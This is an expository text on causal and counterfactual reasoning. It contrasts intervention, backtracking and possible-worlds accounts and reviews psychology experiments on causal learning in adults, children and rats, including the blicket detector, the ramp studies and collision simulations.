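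The programs defined in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) also read from a tape of random bits, which take the place of the background factors. Running an altered program with fresh bits shows what the change would do in general, while reusing the bits from the actual case shows what it would have done that time. Similarly, the forum post *What is a counterfactual* notes that nobody can say how a different move in a game would have turned out without knowing whether the die roll would have been the same.

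Programs can also behave in ways that equations cannot. Ibeling and Icard describe two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who would each help Alf if he were in trouble, but not if the other was already helping. If Alf were in trouble, each would look, see nobody on the way and set out, so both would go. But if the program holds "Bea is going" true from the start, Cam sees her and stays at home. This could not happen with structural equations, because fixing a variable at the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing else. Using separate variables for Bea's actions at each moment would remove the conflict, but Ibeling and Icard consider that requirement too strict.

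*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) uses simulation programs to model how people judge causes. In one scene, ball A hits ball B, which then rolls through a gate. To find out whether B would have gone through anyway, the program reruns the scene without A, keeping everything else the same. B moves exactly as it did originally until A would have hit it. After that, the program adds small random changes to B's velocity. In the paper's illustration, B misses the gate in three out of four runs, so the program gives a 75 percent probability that A made the difference.

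The noise represents the observer's uncertainty about where B would have gone, not necessarily randomness in how balls move. It starts only at the point of departure because the observer saw what happened before that. Fresh noise is a reasonable way to represent a bump on a part of the table that B never crossed, since B's actual path contains no information about the bump. But it would be a mistake to represent a steady tilt of the whole table this way, because the tilt would have affected the imagined path too, and B's actual path could have revealed it.

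The same method works for agents. In another of Gerstenberg's scenes, a blue agent moves boxes out of the way so that a red agent, which cannot move them, can reach a star in time. To imagine the scene without blue, the program has red plan a different route, and the uncertainty is about what red would choose to do.

### What different scenarios require

Forecasting under ordinary conditions, such as predicting a storm this evening after the barometer has fallen, may not require causal knowledge, as long as whatever produced the past frequencies continues. The same is often true of imagining something that happens by itself. For example, a person can imagine tomorrow's race in the rain by thinking of past rainy races. The imagined scene should then also include the likely causes of rain, such as dark clouds.

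To work out a hypothetical scenario in which somebody changes something from outside, an AI system needs causal rules or records of similar interventions. The background factors keep the probabilities that the present evidence gives them. There is no outcome yet, so the system doesn't need abduction from one.

A counterfactual needs causal rules and also information about the case that occurred. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) explores this with a boat pushed off course by an unseen current. Suppose a world model predicts that steering north will take the boat 10 metres north on average. It steers north and ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east. Where would it have ended up by steering east? The proposed estimate is:

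imagined outcome = actual outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action

If the prediction for steering east is 10 metres east, the answer is 13 metres east. The extra 3 metres carry over the effect of the current, so the method serves the same purpose as abduction without estimating the current itself.

The paper proves that no amount of ordinary training data can justify this step without a further assumption. It assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. This assumption fails for a worn motor that delivers only part of the commanded power, because the size of the disturbance then depends on the command. In four simulated environments, the predictions explained 38–46 percent of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without the correction and 86–96 percent with it. The researchers also used the correction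 to search for an action that would have reached a goal. The search found one in 35–69 percent of cases, compared with 14–23 percent for a planner that had the true simulator but not the actual outcome.

*WhatIf* (2026), a world model for robots that handle objects, samples one complete physical situation, including hidden properties and noise. It then simulates every candidate action in that same situation, so the imagined outcomes differ only because of the actions.

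### What to hold fixed

So far, every imagined change has come from outside the model. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) describes an alternative. In a deterministic model, the rules and the background factors together determine everything that happens, so for something to have been different, either a rule must have failed or the background must have been different. An intervention overrides a rule and keeps the background, while backtracking keeps all the rules and traces the imagined fact back to a change in the background that would have produced it.

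Intervention and backtracking can give opposite answers. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) describes a factory in which one stop signal has halted two production lines, and asks whether line B would have kept running if line A had. An intervention on line A leaves the signal on, so line B still stops. Under backtracking, line A could have kept running only if there had been no signal, so line B would have kept running too.

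Backtracking can also have several solutions. On the stormy low-pressure day, the barometer might have stayed steady because its mechanism stuck, and the storm would still have come. Or the pressure might have been normal, in which case the probability of a storm is 0.125. If the two explanations are equally likely, the combined probability of a storm is about 0.56. Under an intervention on the needle, it is 1.

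Von Kügelgen and colleagues work through a numerical case with three rules: *X* = *U*<sub>X</sub>, *Y* = *X* + *U*<sub>Y</sub> and *Z* = *X* + *Y* + *U*<sub>Z</sub>. The background factors are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In the actual case *X* = 1, *Y* = 2 and *Z* = 2, so the background factors must be 1, 1 and −1. The supposition that *Y* is 3 then has at least six readings:

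| Reading | *X* | *Z* |
|---|---|---|
| Observe *Y* = 3 in a new case | 1.5 on average | 4.5 on average |
| Set *Y* to 3 in a new case | 0 on average | 3 on average |
| Set *Y* to 3 in the actual case | 1 | 3 |
| Backtrack, changing only *U*<sub>Y</sub> | 1 | 3 |
| Backtrack, changing only *U*<sub>X</sub> | 2 | 4 |
| Backtrack, changing both equally | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose among the last three by adding a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds, given the actual one. The distribution can give more weight to backgrounds that are close to the actual one, to backgrounds that are common in general, or to some mixture of the two. If *U*<sub>X</sub> and *U*<sub>Y</sub> are equally easy to change, the most likely alternative is the last row. Liu and colleagues extend the idea to cases where the actual background is uncertain, as with the front and the moist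 air. They shift the whole distribution over backgrounds onto those that would produce the imagined fact, while keeping the average squared distance as small as possible. They describe this as a modelling choice, and it depends on how distance between backgrounds is measured.

Backtracking requires less causal knowledge than intervention does. If *X* and *Y* are always equal, *X* might cause *Y*, *Y* might cause *X*, or a common cause might set both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that such models give identical backtracking answers if the same background conditions always produce the same values in each model. A system could therefore backtrack perfectly without knowing which variables cause which, so evidence that it backtracks would not show that it has this knowledge.

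Backtracking also fails when the supposition contradicts the rules, as supposing that *X* and *Y* are unequal would here. The philosopher Tyrus Fisher proposes backtracking where possible and otherwise making as few interventions as possible. James Woodward, another philosopher, assigns backtracking to diagnosis and intervention to questions about whether one thing causes another. This division seems the most sensible. An engineer asking why line A might have kept running wants to hear about the signal, while one about to restart line A by hand needs to know that line B will stay off. People use both readings, depending on the context.

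Even an intervention leaves some choices open. "If ball A had not hit ball B" could mean that A was absent, that it was slower or that it started somewhere else, and B might move differently in each case. The causal model predicts the consequences of each change, but the question or its context has to determine which change to make.

### Similar worlds or altered models

Before causal models provided a theory of counterfactuals, the philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) proposed that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. Iranzo-Ribera (2022), in *Scientific counterfactuals as make-believe*, gives the example of a match that would have lit if someone had struck it. In some possible worlds someone strikes it in a room without oxygen, but those worlds differ from ours more than necessary,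 so they don't affect whether the counterfactual is true.

The theory explains why adding to a supposition can reverse the conclusion. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) discusses Lewis's example of a party that would have been lively if Otto had come, but dreary if both Otto and Anna had come. Both claims can be true because the nearest world with Otto at the party need not have Anna there.

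Saying what makes worlds similar is difficult. The philosopher Kit Fine raised the case of President Nixon and a button that launches nuclear missiles. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a disconnected switch prevents the war looks much more like ours. Lewis answered by ranking the criteria for similarity. The first is to avoid large, widespread violations of natural law, and the second is to match our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible. This favours worlds that share our history until shortly before Nixon presses the button, when a "small miracle" makes him do so. A second small miracle in the switch would not restore an exact match afterwards, because the press would still leave traces.

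Pearl replaces the miracle with an intervention. Pressing the button requires no change to the switch, so the switch stays connected. He shows that the three-step procedure can be restated in terms of similar worlds if we treat worlds with the same history as equally similar and divide probability among them in proportion to how likely each was beforehand. The two accounts can therefore give the same answers in particular cases, but in the causal account the ranking of worlds follows from the causal rules and doesn't have to be specified in advance.

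The similarity account is more flexible about backtracking. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes two children who throw rocks at a bottle, and the first child's rock breaks it. If the nearest world in which the second child doesn't throw is one in which neither does, the bottle survives, and the second child's throw counts as a cause of the breakage. A standard intervention avoids this odd result because it keeps the first child's throw, so the bottle still breaks.

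Possible worlds are also complete, whereas a causal model covers only a few variables. Iranzo-Ribera argues that their completeness makes possible worlds a poor fit for scientific models, which often describe impossible things such as a pendulum with a weightless string. On the standard similarity account, any claim about what would follow from a metaphysical impossibility is trivially true. But when researchers asked biologists about a population equation that allows fractions of a rabbit, most judged one consequence true and another false according to the mathematics. A small model is also closer to what a person or machine could store. Pearl argues that people could not agree so quickly about counterfactuals unless they shared a compact, highly structured representation. He proposes causal rules as that representation, though he acknowledges that the psychological evidence is mixed.

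## Evidence that people's general knowledge is causal

Pearl's argument that people must share a compact causal representation is partly about psychology. Psychologists have tested similar claims since the early 1990s, mostly against the older view that people learn how strongly events are associated and need no notion of cause.

### Associations and causal structure

The best-known associative theory is a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to describe conditioning in animals. Each cue *i* has a strength *V*<sub>i</sub>, which measures how strongly it leads the learner to expect the outcome. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by

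Δ*V*<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> × β × (λ − Σ*V*)

Here α<sub>i</sub> is how noticeable the cue is, β is a learning rate, λ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present. Suppose α × β is 0.2 and the learner starts with no expectations. If the barometer falls and a storm comes, the barometer's strength rises from 0 to 0.2. A second such day raises it to 0.36. If another cue already predicts the storm, Σ*V* is close to 1 and the barometer gains very little.

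Over many days of the barometer diary, with a constant background cue and the same learning rate every day, the barometer's strength settles at about 0.52. This is the probability of a storm when the barometer falls (0.656) minus the probability when it does not (0.132), a difference psychologists call ΔP. If air pressure is also a cue, its strength settles at about 0.7 and the barometer's strength drops to about 0. The rule therefore discounts the barometer without representing causes.

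It would do the same under Graph B, where pushing the needle down causes storms, because the diary would be identical. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) raise this objection to associative theories in general. When one event causes a second and the second causes an outcome, a learner who treats both events as competing cues will not see that they form a causal chain.

Waldmann and Hagmayer defend the rival account, in which people begin with assumptions about what could cause what. These assumptions may come from the order of events, other people's explanations or experience with similar things. For example, most people assume that a switch controls a light and not the reverse, even if they know nothing about the wiring. People then use their observations to estimate how often the causes occur and how strong their effects are.

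Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) distinguish how strong a causal link is from whether it exists. Their measure for whether a link exists, causal support, compares how well the data fit a causal graph with the link and one without it. Causal support matched several existing sets of human judgments better than both ΔP and causal power, which adjusts ΔP for cases where something else would have produced the effect anyway.

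A better fit to such judgments is only indirect evidence, since a learner could judge the strength of a relationship well without knowing what an intervention would do. In *Beyond the Information Given*, Waldmann, Hagmayer and Blaisdell (2006) treat the ability to distinguish observing from intervening as a sign of knowledge beyond covariations. Researchers can test for this ability by asking people about interventions they have never seen.

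### Seeing and doing

One of Waldmann and Hagmayer's experiments closely resembles the case of two graphs for one diary. Forty-eight students read about three invented substances in chimpanzees' blood. Half read that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan, and the other half read that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. All the students then studied the same records of 20 animals. Eight animals had raised levels of all three substances, eight had normal levels of all three, and the other four were exceptions to this pattern.

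The students then imagined 20 new animals and estimated how many would have raised xanthan. In some questions a doctor had only measured the animals' sonin, and in others the doctor had changed it with an injection. The table gives the average estimates, with the causal model's answers in brackets.

| What happened to sonin | Pixin causes both | Sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan |
|---|---|---|
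| Doctor found it raised | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| Doctor raised it | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| Doctor found it normal | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| Doctor lowered it | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

The two groups had the same records, so they were right to give similar answers about measured sonin. But their estimates differed by five animals when the doctor raised the sonin. A theory based only on the association between sonin and xanthan must predict the same answer for both groups.

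The students were less accurate about lowering sonin. Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that some had trouble imagining what would happen if a normal level fell further. In later experiments, some participants seem to have answered questions about interventions as if they were about observations. The estimates that averaged 9.0 also had a standard deviation of almost 6, so many students' answers were far from 10.

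A further experiment tested whether people used the records or relied only on the graph. Thirty-two students learned that an infection in dogs causes both stomach trouble and antibodies. In one group's records 16 of 20 dogs had the infection, and in the other's only 4 did. If a vet induces stomach trouble in 20 new dogs, about 15 should have antibodies according to the first set of records and 5 according to the second. The students' estimates averaged 13.3 and 8.3, so they used the infection rate, though not fully. Evidence that they used the strength of the causal links when predicting interventions was weaker and reached significance only on a one-tailed test.

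Associative theorists usually distinguish two kinds of learning, which gives them a possible reply. In classical conditioning, an animal learns what predicts what, and in instrumental conditioning it learns what its own actions bring about. Someone could learn from the first that barometers predict storms and from the second that tampering with barometers doesn't affect the weather. But the students had no experience of interventions, so they could not have learned the second kind of association. Meder, Hagmayer and Waldmann (2005), in *Doing After Seeing*, also object that theories with two separate kinds of learning fail to express what observing and acting have in common. Assuming that people transfer the observed association to their actions would not help, because that would give the wrong answer whenever two events have a common cause.

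A stronger reply is that the task encouraged causal reasoning. The researchers told the students the causal structure, drew the graph and let them study the records for as long as they liked. Theorists who believe that people ignore causal structure make this claim about learning from one case at a time. The experiments therefore refute the view that people have only associations, but much everyday learning could still be associative.

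Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, used a task without statistics. They told students that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D occurred. They then asked whether A would have occurred if B had not. Seventy-nine percent said yes, as expected if they imagined an intervention on B, which would leave A unchanged. Other students read the same statements in the form "if A then B". Only 36 percent of them said that A would still be true if B were false, although logically A would have to be false. The two versions had 238 participants in total.

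In another of their experiments, 78 students read that component A of a rocket ship causes component B to operate. Of those asked to suppose that B "were not operating", 68 percent said that A would still operate. Of those asked to suppose that something had prevented B from operating, 89 percent did. The first wording leaves room for backtracking, since B might have stopped because A did, while the second describes an intervention. Nearly everyone in both groups said that B would stop if A did. The students could therefore remove an effect and leave its cause in place, which is the kind of local change that the strong thesis requires, although the system had only two parts.

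People are much worse at working out causal structure themselves. In *Learning Causal Structure* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2002), people who only observed a causal chain treated the possible causes as independent and systematically chose the wrong model. *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) found that people who could intervene chose the correct model more often. The main advantage seems to have been a clue from timing, since whatever changes just after a person acts is probably an effect of the action. Better statistical information from the interventions did not explain the improvement.

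People's causal knowledge therefore seems to depend heavily on sources such as time order, action and prior assumptions, which can identify causes when frequencies alone cannot. Griffiths and Tenenbaum later point out that people can infer a cause from so few cases that no statistical test would reach significance. Such inferences need strong prior assumptions, and people sometimes see causes that do not exist.

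### Children and rats

Causal knowledge is a better candidate for the basis of general knowledge if children acquire it before they start school. Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004), in *A theory of causal learning in children*, propose that children aged two to four already build "causal maps". They compare these to an animal's mental map of a maze, which lets it find a new route when it starts from a place it has not started from before. A child with a causal map could likewise predict the result of an action without having tried it or been rewarded for it.

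Much of the evidence comes from the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. In a simple test, block A sets off the box by itself, block B does not, and the two together do. Three- and four-year-olds mostly say that A is a blicket and B is not. Rescorla and Wagner's rule gives the same result, so this test does not show whether the children's knowledge is causal or associative.

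In a harder test, blocks A and B first set off the box together. The experimenter then puts A on the box alone. If nothing happens, B must be a blicket, but if the box lights up, B may or may not be one. Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, B's strength is the same in both cases, because the strength of an absent cue does not change. But children call B a blicket much more often when A alone did not set off the box.

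Associative theorists later revised the rule so that the strength of an absent cue could change too, and the revised rule can explain this result. The revised rule has more difficulty explaining a finding by David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alison Gopnik. When A worked alone, four-year-olds were more willing to call B a blicket if they had seen earlier that most blocks were blickets. This makes sense if the children were weighing possible causes, because B is more likely to be a cause when most blocks are blickets.

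Younger children may learn that one event predicts another without realizing that they can produce the first to cause the second. Two-year-olds readily learned such predictions when the objects were physically connected, but unlike children of almost four, they did not spontaneously produce the first event to try to make the second happen. The two-year-olds did so if a person had started the first event or if the objects touched each other. Predictive knowledge can therefore exist without a general causal rule, at least in toddlers and for some kinds of event.

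The best-known test in animals is a 2006 experiment by Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues. Rats learned that a light came before a tone and, on other occasions, before food, which made the light a common cause of both. Some rats then heard the tone by itself, and others could produce it by pressing a new lever. The rats that only heard the tone searched the food tray more often than the rats that had produced it. When the experiment used a different sound that had come directly before food, rats that produced the sound searched as often as rats that only heard it.

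Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that the rats treated the tone as evidence of the light only if they had not caused the tone themselves. Dominic Dwyer and other critics answered that a rat pressing a lever has less opportunity to search for food. Pressing the lever for the second sound did not reduce searching, which partly answers this objection. But the rats may have expected food only weakly after the tone, and a weak expectation could be easier to disrupt. Munir Gunes Kutlu and Nestor Schmajuk showed in simulations that a more elaborate conditioning model can produce the rats' behaviour. The evidence for causal knowledge is therefore much less secure in rats than in people, who can answer questions about an intervention without carrying it out.

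### Statistics with a cause attached

Causal knowledge may also explain a well-known failure in reasoning about probabilities. Suppose 1 percent of women at a screening have breast cancer, and 80 percent of those with cancer test positive. Of those without cancer, 15 percent test positive too. If a woman tests positive, the probability that she has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.15) = 0.05

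Many people give a far higher figure because they neglect the base rate, the 1 percent of women who have cancer. Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum suggested in 2007 that people have difficulty because the problem gives no cause for the false positives, so people can't fit them into a causal model. In their alternative version, 30 percent of women have a harmless cyst, and half of those women test positive. The correct answer is still about 5 percent.

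*When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?* (McNair and Feeney, 2014) reviews results in which about 15 percent of participants solved the standard version of the problem, compared with about 45 percent for the version with cysts. The share who neglected the base rate fell from about 30 percent to under 10 percent.

McNair and Feeney had less success in three experiments. Krynski and Tenenbaum's two versions of the problem had differed in the number of statistics as well as in the presence of a cause, so McNair and Feeney gave both groups the same figures. In the first experiment, participants had to do a second task at the same time, and a cause did not increase the number of correct answers, though it may have reduced base-rate neglect. A cause did help in the other two experiments, but fewer people reached the correct answer than in the original study.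 Even in that study, more than half of the participants had failed to solve the version with a cause. A causal explanation helps some people organise the numbers, but it doesn't make them good at calculating.

In *The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty*, Hayes, Hawkins and colleagues (2014) asked people for estimates across several observations. The estimates were more stable when false positives had a causal explanation. Without one, people treated the false positives as random. This difference is reasonable, because a cyst that causes one false positive will probably cause another, while a random error probably will not happen again. People must have inferred this from the cause, because the percentages they were given do not include it.

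### Causal stories about blocks and ramps

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the causal structure. Shin and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people whose only task is to predict an outcome spontaneously construct a causal model or simply learn which features predict which outcomes.

The first experiment tested 482 adults with a blicket detector. On each trial, participants saw a black or white cube or cylinder on the machine and predicted whether the machine was on. For most participants, only shape or only colour mattered. After the last trial, the researchers unexpectedly asked which of four pictures the participants had just seen.

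In the two groups that had completed 16 trials with a single relevant feature, only 45 percent chose the right picture. Another 30 percent chose the object that shared the relevant feature but not the irrelevant one. For example, if shape mattered and the last object was a black cube, they chose the white cube. This mistake was more common than the opposite one, which in this example would be choosing the black cylinder. The difference was significant in the group that received no feedback on the last trial (p = .01) but not quite in the group that did (p = .06).

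A third group completed only two trials and had little chance to learn the rule. They remembered the last object better, and their mistakes did not favour either feature. A fourth group, for whom both shape and colour mattered, also remembered the object better and made both kinds of mistake about equally often. So learning what mattered for the prediction had made people worse at remembering the rest. But participants could have remembered their own last answer and chosen a picture to match it, or confused the last object with an earlier one.

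In the second experiment, 359 people watched videos of a cube sliding down a ramp and stopping at one of four positions. The colours of the cube and the ramp indicated how much friction each had. Both affected where the cube stopped, but only one determined whether it crossed a finish line between the second and third positions. After predicting many times whether the cube would cross the line, participants were asked at which position it would stop. When the correct position was next to the line and participants mistakenly chose a neighbouring one, their choice was on the correct side of the line an estimated 90 percent of the time. When the researchers moved the line, the typical mistakes changed, although the cubes stopped in the same places.

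People made similar errors after only four trials, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The result still shows that people keep the distinctions that matter for their task and blur the others. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that people could do this without a causal model. A person who had learned only that red cubes cross the line and black ones do not would make the same mistakes.

The third experiment was designed to distinguish between the two accounts. Its 239 participants saw only a picture of the cube at the start and one of its final position. For half of them, the ramp sloped down towards the finish line on the right, so the cube could have slid there. For the others, the ramp faced the opposite way, yet the cube still ended up on the right. Both groups learned about equally well to predict whether the cube would cross the line, reaching around 80 percent accuracy.

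The researchers then introduced new cubes or ramps, and in some trials turned the ramp around. The causal model allows for three stories about what moved the cube:

| Story | Ramp slopes down to the right | Ramp slopes down to the left |
|---|---|---|
| The cube slides down the ramp | Right | Left |
| Something unseen pushes the cube towards the line | Right | Right |
| The ramp drives the cube upwards | Left | Right |

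Before training, the model gives sliding a probability of 96 percent. If the ramp slopes down to the right in training, sliding fits what happens and remains by far the most probable story. If the ramp slopes down to the left, sliding becomes much less probable, and the other two stories fit equally well. Their predictions are the same for that ramp but differ for one that slopes the other way.

People's answers followed this pattern. After training with a ramp that sloped down to the right, 95 of 120 participants gave answers that all fitted the sliding story, so they expected the cubes to go left when the ramp faced left. After training with the other ramp, 45 of 119 participants gave answers that fitted a ramp that drives cubes upwards, 27 gave answers that fitted an unseen push, and 7 gave answers that fitted sliding. The other 40 gave answers that did not fit any one story. The 119 participants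 were divided over which way the cubes would go when the ramp turned around.

The causal model, with 7 adjustable parameters, had a correlation of .97 with the percentages of people choosing each answer. The feature-based model, with 16, had a correlation of .96. That difference is too small to count as evidence for either model. The typical error was 4.9 percentage points for the causal model and 6.2 for the feature-based model, and with about 120 people in each group, sampling error alone would be about 4 or 5 points for many of the percentages. Neither model had to predict new data, because both were fitted to the same answers used to compare them.

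The causal model has fewer parameters, which favours it somewhat, but the count leaves out much of what the researchers built into the model. They wrote its three stories themselves and used the same physics program that had produced the experiment's pictures. One of the seven parameters divides the probability between an unseen push and a ramp that drives cubes upwards. Its fitted value gives the push 37 percent. Among the 72 people whose answers fitted one of those two stories, almost exactly the same share gave answers that fitted the push.

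The asymmetry between the two groups is better evidence. Shin and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that the direction of the ramp in training would affect how people responded when it was turned around. The feature-based model could not produce this effect, because none of its features recorded that the ramp had been turned around. Someone could add such a feature and improve the fit, but only after seeing the results. The experiment therefore rules out this feature-based model, but not every possible one.

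An associative theorist could also say that the second group had two conflicting habits, a lifelong one of expecting things to go downhill and a new one of expecting these cubes to go uphill. If each person had guessed a side on each of the two trials with the reversed ramp, about half would have changed sides between trials. At most a third did, which suggests that many had settled on one explanation, although some may have repeated their previous answer. When asked to explain their choices, people mentioned a mechanism such as friction or momentum in 23 percent of their explanations and said they had guessed in another 23 percent.

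The best explanation of the results is that many people, though not all, used general causal knowledge to fill in an event they had not seen. Bechlivanidis and Lagnado report a similar effect in perception in *Time Reordered*. They showed people a clip in which one object started to move before the object that seemed to set it in motion did. Viewers reported the events in causal order. They also failed to recognise the clip they had seen, and preferred one in which the cause came first.

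### Violations of independence

If people reason with causal graphs, they should respect the independence that the graphs imply. For example, once they know the air pressure, the barometer reading should not change how likely they think a storm is. Yet in experiments by the psychologist Bob Rehder and others, people routinely judge one effect of a known cause to be more likely if another effect is also present, as we would expect if they associated the effects directly with each other.

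People also have trouble reasoning about two causes of the same effect. In the earlier weather model, learning that a storm occurred at low pressure raised the probability of a front from 0.1 to 0.125. Then learning that the air was moist should return the probability to 0.1, because moist air is enough to explain the storm. Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie found that people typically adjust too little or not at all. People also tend to ignore alternative causes when they predict an effect from one of its causes, although they consider them when reasoning from the effect back to the cause.

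One defence is that people reason correctly, but with a different graph from the one the experimenter gave them. They may suppose that something could interfere with both effects. A steady barometer despite low pressure would then suggest interference, and people would be right to think a storm less likely. This explanation is plausible for many everyday systems, but researchers can too easily invent a hidden factor for each violation after the fact. The defence is convincing only if they measure people's beliefs about such factors or vary them.

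Another explanation is that people have the right graph but take shortcuts when they use it. Zachary Davis and Rehder propose that people imagine a few possible states of the system, starting with states in which everything is present or everything is absent. If they stop early, these states have too much influence on the answer, and the effects seem more strongly correlated than the graph implies.

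Rehder and Michael Waldmann found larger violations when people had only read a description of the causal relationships than when they had seen data those relationships produced. So at least some of the errors come from how researchers present the problem. The finding also means that telling people the causal structure does not ensure that they reason according to it.

The violations count against the view that people calculate exactly as a causal model does, but they do not support the purely associative account, which cannot explain why the chimpanzee records led to different predictions under the two graphs. The same experiment shows signs of both kinds of knowledge, because the students mostly, but not completely, disregarded an association that the intervention had made irrelevant. When pixin caused both other substances, changing sonin should not have affected xanthan, yet the students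 expected raised xanthan in 9.0 animals if the doctor raised sonin and 6.3 if the doctor lowered it.

### How much people know about mechanisms

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil raised a different difficulty in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write step-by-step explanations of how they worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for knowledge of facts and procedures, so general overconfidence does not fully explain it.

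People can have a causal model of a toilet without knowing how it works, because a causal rule does not have to describe a mechanism. "Pressing the handle makes the toilet flush" is a causal rule if it correctly predicts what would happen if someone pressed the handle. In a similar example from Shin and colleagues, a person planning a route through a building only needs to know that turning the knob opens the door, although turning it requires much more detailed control of the hand.

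David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo developed a way to measure what a coarse causal rule leaves out. It calculates how much an intervention on the cause reveals about the effect. If a light can only be on or off, describing the switch's exact position adds no information about the light beyond which of two settings the switch is in. For a dimmable lamp, the two-setting description would lose information. In Kinney and Lombrozo's experiments, people preferred simpler causal explanations as long as these kept the information needed for the decision at hand.

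This reply supports the claim that people's knowledge is causal, but it also implies that this knowledge is limited. Someone who knows only that the handle makes the toilet flush cannot predict what will happen if the float sticks or the chain breaks. That would require separate rules for the parts inside the tank. The strong thesis may therefore be true of people only at the level of handles and flushes, where they often act, because most people have no rules about the mechanism that they could change.

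## Evidence that people imagine scenarios with causal knowledge

A person who knows only that the handle makes the toilet flush can still imagine what would have happened if nobody had touched the handle. But people who know a causal rule may not use it when they imagine scenarios. Most research on this question concerns counterfactuals, and it often doesn't distinguish between two claims. The first is that people rely on imagined alternatives to make causal judgments. For example, they decide whether a ball broke a window by imagining the scene without the ball. The second is that people rely on causal knowledge to imagine those alternatives, in this case what they know about balls and glass.

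Either claim could be true without the other. People could base their judgment about the ball on an imagined unbroken window, but imagine that window by remembering other windows rather than by using causal rules. Or they could use causal rules to imagine scenarios but recognise causes directly, by seeing one object push another. Only the second claim is about what general knowledge contains. Researchers test the first claim by keeping the actual events the same, varying what would have happened otherwise, and recording people's causal judgments. They test the second by varying the causal structure and recording what people imagine.

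### Imagined alternatives in causal judgments

The program that reran a collision without ball A is part of a theory called the counterfactual simulation model. According to this theory, people run similar simulations in their minds. The more certain they are that the outcome would have been different without A, the more strongly they should agree that A caused it. Ball B missed the gate in three runs out of four, so people should be about 75 percent confident that it would have missed without A.

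Gerstenberg describes a test with 18 animated clips of colliding balls, A and B. One group of people judged whether A had caused B to go through a gate. Another group judged whether B would have missed the gate if A had not been there. Across the clips, the two groups' average answers had a correlation of .96.

The main rival is the force-dynamics model, which explains causal judgments entirely by what actually happened, so people don't have to imagine what would have happened otherwise. In this model, people compare the direction in which an object was already tending with the force that something else exerted on it. If a toy boat was not heading for a buoy and a fan blew it there, the fan "caused" the boat to hit the buoy. If the boat was already heading for the buoy and the fan pushed it the same way, the fan "enabled" the boat to hit it.

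To distinguish the two theories, the researchers made pairs of clips with identical collisions. In one pair, A knocked B away from the gate. Without A, B would have been blocked in the first clip and gone through the gate in the second. People said A had prevented B from going through in the second clip but not in the first. In another pair, B went through the gate both times, but people said A had caused this in only one clip. The forces between the balls were the same within each pair, so the force-dynamics model has to predict the same judgments for both clips. Its defenders could count the obstacle in B's path as part of B's tendency, but they would then have to work out where B would have gone without A, which is the rival theory's method.

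A further experiment recorded where people looked before the balls collided. The researchers counted the rapid eye movements that ended near the path B would have taken without A. These made up 24 percent of eye movements among people who had to judge what would have happened without A, 27 percent among those who had to judge whether A caused or prevented the outcome, and 8 percent among those who only had to judge how B had passed or missed the gate. People therefore seem to work out B's alternative path when they expect a causal question, even if nobody mentions an alternative, and to do so much less when they don't expect one. Because these eye movements came before the collision, people were forecasting B's path, and the forecast became a counterfactual only when A knocked B off course.

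People's judgments of responsibility depend on more than whether the outcome would have been different. In one clip, ball A hits a stationary ball B, which knocks a third ball, E, into the gate. People agree that E would have gone in without B, because A would have hit E instead, yet they consider B fairly responsible. In another clip, E rolls into the gate untouched, but only because B has knocked A out of its way. People agree that E would have missed without B, yet they assign B little responsibility.

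Gerstenberg explains these judgments with a second imagined change. As well as removing B, the model shifts it slightly and checks whether E would have gone through the gate differently. In the first clip, B affects only how E goes through the gate, and in the second, only whether it does. The model's final judgment is a weighted sum of the two, and the weights differ from person to person. This addition brings the theory closer to its rival, because a ball usually affects how another moves by exerting a force on it.

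If A knocks E into the gate just before B would have done so, people give A the highest possible rating, although E would have gone in anyway. A weighted sum should give A a lower rating. Gerstenberg leaves this mismatch as a problem for future work.

The theory also applies to the scenes in which a blue agent moves boxes for a red one. People hold blue less responsible for red's success when red would have reached the star without help, even if both agents act exactly as they do when red needs the help. But judgments of responsibility depend on intentions as well as on the imagined alternative. People held blue partly responsible for red's failure when blue had tried to block red's way, even though another box already blocked the way.

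Outside simple laboratory scenes, people's causal and counterfactual explanations often cite different factors. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes a story in which a man drives home by an unusual route and a drunk driver swerves into him. People tend to say that the accident would not have happened if he had taken his usual route, but that the drunk driver caused it. In another story, a woman can win chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head within 30 seconds. She picks one of two envelopes, gets the harder sum and fails. Asked to complete "it wouldn't have happened if", people mostly mention her choice of envelope. Asked to complete "it happened because", they mention the time limit, the lack of pen and paper or her poor mathematics just as often.

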